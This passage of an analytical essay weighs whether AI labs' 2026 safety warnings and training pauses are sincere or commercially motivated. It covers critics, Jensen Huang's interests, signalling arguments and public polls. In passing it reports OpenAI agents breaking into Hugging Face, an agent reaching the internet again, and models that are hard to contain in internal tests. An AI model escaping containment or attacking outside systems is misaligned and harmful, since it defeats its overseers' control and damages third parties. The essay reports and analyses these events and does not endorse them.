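The order shows that a government can act quickly against a lab without a new law, though export controls are an odd tool for judging whether a model is safe. Amodei now wants Congress to create a better one. As quoted by Lifland, he would let the government block training, internal deployment or commercial releases that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

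### The cases of 2026 compared

| Who decided, and when | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What let work resume, or would | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The break-in at Hugging Face, then Astra's possible cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger security, which OpenAI checked itself | Delayed training, and 20% more computing power for monitoring |
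| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet again | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 6–11 days | A closed gap and more red-teaming | Up to 11 days without its best models |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard of safety | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | A later model; two or three days of progress by Lifland's estimate |
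| Anthropic, November | Training of any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve later ones | 14 days each time | The end of the wait | Slower research during the wait |
| Anthropic, by November | Misuse classifiers that are not good enough | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Better classifiers | Postponed launches |
| US Commerce Department, June | An order under export controls | Availability of Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days | Presumably the government's permission | 19 days of sales |

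Individual companies do make short, partial stops. None of the voluntary ones depended on a rival stopping too, which supports Huang's claim that labs can hold back. They also fit the labs' claim that competition limits how long they can do so. The two pauses in which OpenAI stopped training lasted a total of about three weeks, not counting its largest run. Amodei thinks the field needs an extra year or two. Gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays, even if all progress stopped during each one.

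The companies also continued a lot of other work. OpenAI released the model whose cyber abilities had helped prompt its August slowdown, and held its annual developer conference on 29 September, while training of its most capable models was still paused. Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, three weeks before Amodei disclosed the delay to the next one, and METR had just found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks of a year and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old speed.

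No frontier lab is publicly known to have closed a research programme because it could not show that the work was safe. The nearest comparison may be the robotaxi business, an example Huang likes to use. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, about fourteen months after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's permits. But GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business as its reasons.

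Mills reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Mills also reports that some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say companies should stop training new models entirely. Axios's sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Those accounts are fairly close to the condition Huang set for shutting a lab down, but he was talking about what the labs themselves say, and neither company has said this.

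## Sincerity and commercial interest: how critics and supporters read the statements

No lab has yet given up very much to keep a promise to stop, so people judge the promises largely by what they think of the executives who made them. Some think the executives are trying to sell their products, others think they are frightened, and at least one critic thinks both are true of Amodei.

### Warnings before a stock market listing

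On 27 September the Associated Press (AP) published an analysis by Garance Burke of what the labs might gain by warning that their own models could endanger humanity. ABC News ran it as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Burke suggested that the labs were motivated by the November midterm elections and by the stock market listings from which they and their investors hoped to make a lot of money. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

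A lab that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may matter more to investors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) reports the view of Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, that the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the stock market listings and to prepare for elections that might change the political mood.

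Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that it had just paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's answer is partly convincing, because a listing in 2026 is a poor explanation for what a company asked for years earlier. But it doesn't explain why the warnings became much louder in September. Either the July break-in or the listing could explain that.

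Later events count somewhat against the advertising theory. When Amodei published a longer list of demands and disclosed a training delay on 30 November, the elections were over and Anthropic had already sold its shares. If he had been warning people mainly to win an election or sell shares, he would have had less reason to continue. However, a listed company still has an interest in its share price, and Anthropic's rose that day.

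Disclosure law could also explain some of the warnings. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks, and they can sue if it hides them, so even a cynical lab would put some alarming sentences in its listing documents. The law does not explain voluntary essays or speeches to the Security Council.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different complaint, telling the AP that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as military AI systems that "are already used to kill people". The AP's own list of neglected subjects also included mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres, and hacking incidents. Hacking does not belong on that list, since Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Shoker's point about military use is stronger,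 because a lab could contain its experiments perfectly and still sell a model to an army.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Critics of the labs suspect that safety rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Rolfes thinks the labs can get much of this protection without rules. If the largest labs look like the safest choice, investors will prefer them, and so will companies such as Nvidia and Google that supply computing power. Smaller rivals will then struggle to get money or chips. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, with safety as the stated reason. If he is right, Nvidia benefits from the labs' reputation for caution, and it would be too simple to describe Huang as their opponent.

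Rules can add to large labs' advantage because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If testing, audits and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, a lab that spends $10 billion a year would use 0.5% of its budget on them, while a start-up that spends $100 million would use half.

However, Amodei's proposals are mainly about frontier labs, and no company can build frontier models on $100 million a year. For a company that can afford the chips, the evaluators would be a minor expense. The charge is more serious for developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot monitor how a model is used or withdraw it once it is on other people's computers. Rules that assume a developer can do both would favour labs that keep their weights private, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their best models.

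### Karpf: the concern is real, but someone else should judge

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes what he writes. He is not willing to say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public, advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and beating OpenAI. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

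Amodei could reply that a careful lab has to succeed commercially before others will copy it, and that a listing pays for safety research as well as larger models. That may be true, but the same reply would justify almost anything that made Anthropic richer, so it cannot reassure anyone who shares Karpf's suspicion.

Karpf's main objection is that an industry should not design its own regulation, even if Amodei's motives are perfect. In his view, every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require of others. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. The company's changes to its safety policy lend some support to that prediction.

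He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and large fines stand behind them.
2. A lab's evaluators would have no such backing, and somebody would have to pay them.
3. If they earned what the lab's own staff earn, the money would come from people who are deeply invested in the lab.
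4. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they would eventually apply for a job at the lab.
5. So they would either lose their independence or be outmatched.

The salaries make this a practical worry. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, a fifth of which is $80,000. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic" except what Anthropic can take away.

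METR's conduct so far is better than this comparison suggests. It has publicly faulted Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator mainly interested in pleasing the company would not have done. But Anthropic chose to let METR in and could stop, a weakness that a law would remove. Amodei wants such a law too. In November he also asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. That is no longer self-regulation, so Karpf's description of him as trusting the industry to regulate itself is now somewhat out of date, though Karpf's objection to letting Amodei write the law still applies.

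Karpf would rather regulators use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could be much tougher on the industry over harm its products cause. Huang also wants existing law applied, but he seems to expect that the companies will seldom need restraining, whereas Karpf expects the law to restrain them a great deal.

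### The fear as a hoax

President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The word "hoax" implies that the people giving the warnings know them to be false. That is hard to reconcile with the July attack, which Hugging Face reported before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The milder claim that nobody has good evidence for predictions of the end of the world is much easier to defend. Huang took roughly that position when Trump telephoned him on stage, and Dina points out that he did not adopt Trump's word "hoax".

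The claim about China is partly true, because China would gain if America slowed down alone. But fear of AI is a poor guide to who is helping China. Amodei wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips, while Huang, who rejects the predictions of doom, wants to sell China older chips.

Trump's government has also acted as if the danger could be real. It already evaluates some of the labs' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency. On 29 September, after a White House lunch, Trump announced an agreement with the industry's leaders. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), they promised outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, and the government imposed no new rules. Trump may only have wanted to calm voters before the elections, but outside assessments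 would be unnecessary if the danger were imaginary.

### Sincere and trapped

The employees' letter presents the labs as sincere but caught in a race. If so, executives can mean it when they ask for outside limits and still keep racing until those limits exist.

In September, Joe Benton, formerly on a safety team at Anthropic, publicly explained why he had left. The same month, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in a post on X and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. The AP suggests in its analysis that the labs used Coxon's post to advertise their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed capital.

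Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than anything the executives have said. He gave up a job at a company where even entry-level employees can earn several hundred thousand dollars, about two months before it went public. Employees who leave before a listing usually lose their unvested shares.

Coxon's resignation proves only that he was sincere, though it makes the hoax theory less likely, because someone who had seen the work from inside was worried enough to leave. It does not show that Amodei is trapped in the race, and Coxon does not seem to accept that as an excuse, since he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A junior employee can leave the race only by resigning, but a chief executive can also change what the company does.

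One report supports the idea that the labs want a way to pause development. According to ABC News, OpenAI's representatives said they had discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had good reason to keep these talks private, because subscribers are suing the labs over an alleged agreement to slow down. An executive who talked about a pause only for publicity would probably not have mentioned private conversations with competitors.

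### Huang's interests

Huang suspects the labs of ulterior motives, and the same suspicion applies to him. His company, Nvidia, earns more when the labs grow quickly and less when a government slows them down. His views fit that interest closely. He sees no chance that AI ends the world by 2030, and he opposes both new laws written for AI and a common speed limit.

Huang expects engineers to solve containment, so he can call for closing labs whose models cannot be shown safe and still not expect to lose a customer. If he thought the condition might well be met, the call would go against his own interest, because a closed lab buys no chips, and it would therefore be quite persuasive.

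Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face gives Huang a more direct commercial reason to want labs to contain their agents. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for the company, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date, although TechSpot described Nvidia as already the owner. Once the sale is complete, a similar break-in would be a break-in at Nvidia, so in this case Huang's commercial interest coincides with public safety.

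The purchase also gives Nvidia a larger stake in open models. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and holds more than 3 million models. Huang promised users would not have to use Nvidia's chips, but many presumably will. A market with thousands of customers would make Nvidia less dependent on a few large labs. He recently co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. On 28 July, the day the labs' employees published their letter on pacing, he was in Washington trying to ease concerns about open-source models and Chinese competition, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

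This means he is not a neutral judge of the labs, just as Amodei is not a neutral judge of Nvidia's sales to China. That does not make his arguments wrong, and open models do benefit people who cannot afford to train their own.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Nvidia announced on 23 November that Huang is again its president, chief executive and a member of its board. The board voted unanimously, although its chair had said days earlier that it did not intend to bring him back, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

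Ten days later he testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chip exports. The hearing was not about AI safety, but it tested his trust in responsible companies. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. By his account, the smuggling happens after other manufacturers have built the chips into computers and sold them.

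If Huang is right on both points, Nvidia obeyed the law and the chips still reached people who were not supposed to have them. That complicates his claim to Klein that a company can hold back anything it believes to be unsafe. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he told the senators that knowing the end users was a real problem, because "obviously they're not my customers". A lab that does not know what its agents are doing has a similar problem.

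The answer also weakens Huang's assurance that Nvidia would never supply computing power to systems that people take no part in evaluating. Nvidia can easily refuse to sell to a large American lab, but it would have much more trouble keeping its chips from a developer who rents them through two intermediaries. Huang said the company had developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help identify chips and their locations, though some customers and countries might not accept it. Nvidia probably didn't build it to enforce a moratorium, but something like it would be useful for that too.

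Senators of both parties doubted that Jensen Huang could separate the national interest from Nvidia's. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asking whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Karpf asks much the same about the labs. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. The Republican Katie Britt called his support for selling older chips there "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts, another Republican, said he did not believe Huang at all, but his question was about Huang's disclosures to Nvidia's board, which have little to do with AI.

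Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had made clear that the company complies with export law and had described its new safeguards. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, so the senators' accusations remain unproven. The hearing does establish that Huang has a large commercial interest and that many politicians discount his advice because of it. Fortune (2025) reported that John Kennedy, a Republican on the same committee, had already said that year that he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales to China.

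Huang also testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The administration helps decide what Nvidia may sell abroad, so Huang has a reason to stay on good terms with a president who calls AI risk a hoax. Huang declined to call it a hoax himself, which was a small sign of independence.

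### What could tell the readings apart

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would lose more than it gained by doing it. Suppose a safety gesture earns a lab $1 billion in goodwill, whether or not the lab means it, and a sincere lab also values the extra safety at $5 billion. An insincere lab will make the gesture only if it costs less than $1 billion, while a sincere lab will spend up to $6 billion. Observers can therefore tell the labs apart only if the gesture costs between $1 billion and $6 billion.

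Most of what the labs have done so far required fairly little sacrifice. If the news of Anthropic's training delay caused even part of that day's rise in its shares, a lab that cared only about its share price would have had good reason to make the same announcement.

How much an action should change an observer's mind about a lab's sincerity depends on how much more likely a sincere lab is to take it than an insincere one. Suppose the observer initially thinks the lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If a sincere lab would take the action with probability s and an insincere one with probability i, then once the lab takes it, the probability that it is sincere is s / (s + i). The percentages below are made up to illustrate this.

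| What the lab does | Chance that a sincere lab does it | Chance that an insincere lab does it | Chance that a lab which does it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Admits evaluators whose reports it can edit | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Delays a training run by six weeks | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Gives an outside body the power to stop its training | 30% | 2% | 94% |

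On these numbers, a warning is almost worthless as evidence that a lab is sincere, while handing over the power to stop would be nearly conclusive. Declining to hand it over is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because most sincere labs would also decline. A lab that declines still has about a 42% chance of being sincere.

Consistency over time is another possible test of sincerity, but a limited one. Anthropic has loosened some of its voluntary commitments while asking for stricter rules for all labs. This fits both a lab that is trapped in a race and cannot be the only careful one, and a lab that is seeking an advantage over its rivals.

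Lobbying records could help a little. American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support or oppose them. A report could show that a lab ignored a law it praised in public, but not that it was quietly trying to weaken one. A chief executive's private meetings may not appear in the records. In June, after Huang declined to testify at a public hearing on AI, Warren complained that he had still managed to attend a Mar-a-Lago dinner costing $1 million a head, travel abroad to see President Xi and dine privately with Republican senators (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, 2026).

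The best test of sincerity is probably whether an executive supports rules that would hurt their own company at least as much as its rivals. Whether a rule does this depends heavily on its form, since slowing every lab protects the leader's lead but capping capability removes it. Suppose the leading lab is 6 points ahead on some measure of capability and every lab improves by 2 points a month, so the next lab is three months behind. If a law halves everyone's speed, the leader stays 6 points ahead and its rival now needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If the law instead stops everyone at that level, the rival catches up in three months.

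Amodei, whose company Anthropic was winning the race by Karpf's account, wants a controlled pace. Altman and Brockman want ceilings that rise as safeguards improve. Each proposal suits the company behind it a little too well. This may be a coincidence, since both have decent safety arguments and would require the labs to give up a lot of growth. But it would be easier to believe that safety came first if Amodei supported a firm ceiling, or if Altman supported a speed limit that preserved Anthropic's lead.

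| Reading | Who holds it | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings are advertising | Rolfes, in part | Labs stop warning people once they have their money | Labs keep warning people after it starts to cost them sales |
| The labs want rules that hold rivals back | Rolfes and Karpf, in part | Labs support only rules they already meet | Labs support rules that cost them more than their rivals |
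| The concern is real, but the industry should not police itself | Karpf | Labs loosen their promises when the promises begin to restrict them | Labs keep expensive promises without anyone forcing them |
| The fear is a hoax | Trump, and Sacks in milder terms | Outside investigators find that the labs invented or exaggerated incidents | Outsiders confirm serious incidents |
| The leaders are sincere and trapped | Signatories of the employees' letter | Labs stop once they can verify that rivals have stopped | A lab refuses a mutual stop that it could verify |

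The hoax reading is the weakest, because outsiders have already confirmed a serious incident. Karpf's reading is the strongest, partly because it claims less about anyone's state of mind. The last test in the table would be the most informative, but nobody can run it until a government or the labs arrange a stop that each lab can verify.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how much trust people had in "the leaders of AI companies". 3% had a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, just after Altman and Amodei spoke at the United Nations and Huang's interview appeared. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

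Other polls used different questions and got similar answers.

| Poll (2026) | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| CNBC, August | Over 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | 69% don't trust Altman; 70% don't trust Musk |
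| Gallup | Americans | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 |

*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the CNBC results. Only 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the best-liked of the nine executives in the survey. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general, and the result was almost as low as Quinnipiac's. Some of the distrust is therefore probably about companies and AI as such, rather than about what Altman or Amodei said. None of the three questions was about promises to stop.

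In a Reuters/Ipsos poll more closely related to the labs' safety record, nearly three in four Americans said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

If the labs issued their warnings to win public favour, the warnings had not worked by late September. But people seem to believe them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 47% must have held both views (73 + 74 − 100).

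Of the same poll respondents, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When asked about the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Only this last group's position is close to that of moratorium supporters. Claims Journal adds that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that it is unclear how people would rank that against safety.

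The public also agrees with Shoker more than with the labs about what to fear. A Quinnipiac poll found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

### Why an interested speaker can still be right

A commercial motive makes someone's word weaker evidence, but it is not evidence that the opposite is true. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, yet fire is a real danger. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, a listener who put the chance of danger at 10% before hearing it should still put it at 10% afterward.

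Huang benefits when people are calm about AI. Amodei may benefit from alarm in some ways but certainly loses from it in others, because worried customers and governments can limit what he sells. Ignoring everyone with a financial stake would exclude both of them, along with most people who have worked on a frontier model. Groups that campaign against AI without a product to sell also have interests, because they need donors.

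It is more useful to ask which statements go against the speaker's interest. OpenAI had no commercial reason to announce in September that another agent had escaped, so that announcement is easy to believe. Its later claim that it had fixed its security needs an outside check, because the company had a strong incentive to make it. Huang's call to shut the labs depends on a lab admitting that it has no way to contain its experiments. Such an admission would be very credible for the same reason as OpenAI's announcement, but the lab would have more to lose by making it than OpenAI did in September.
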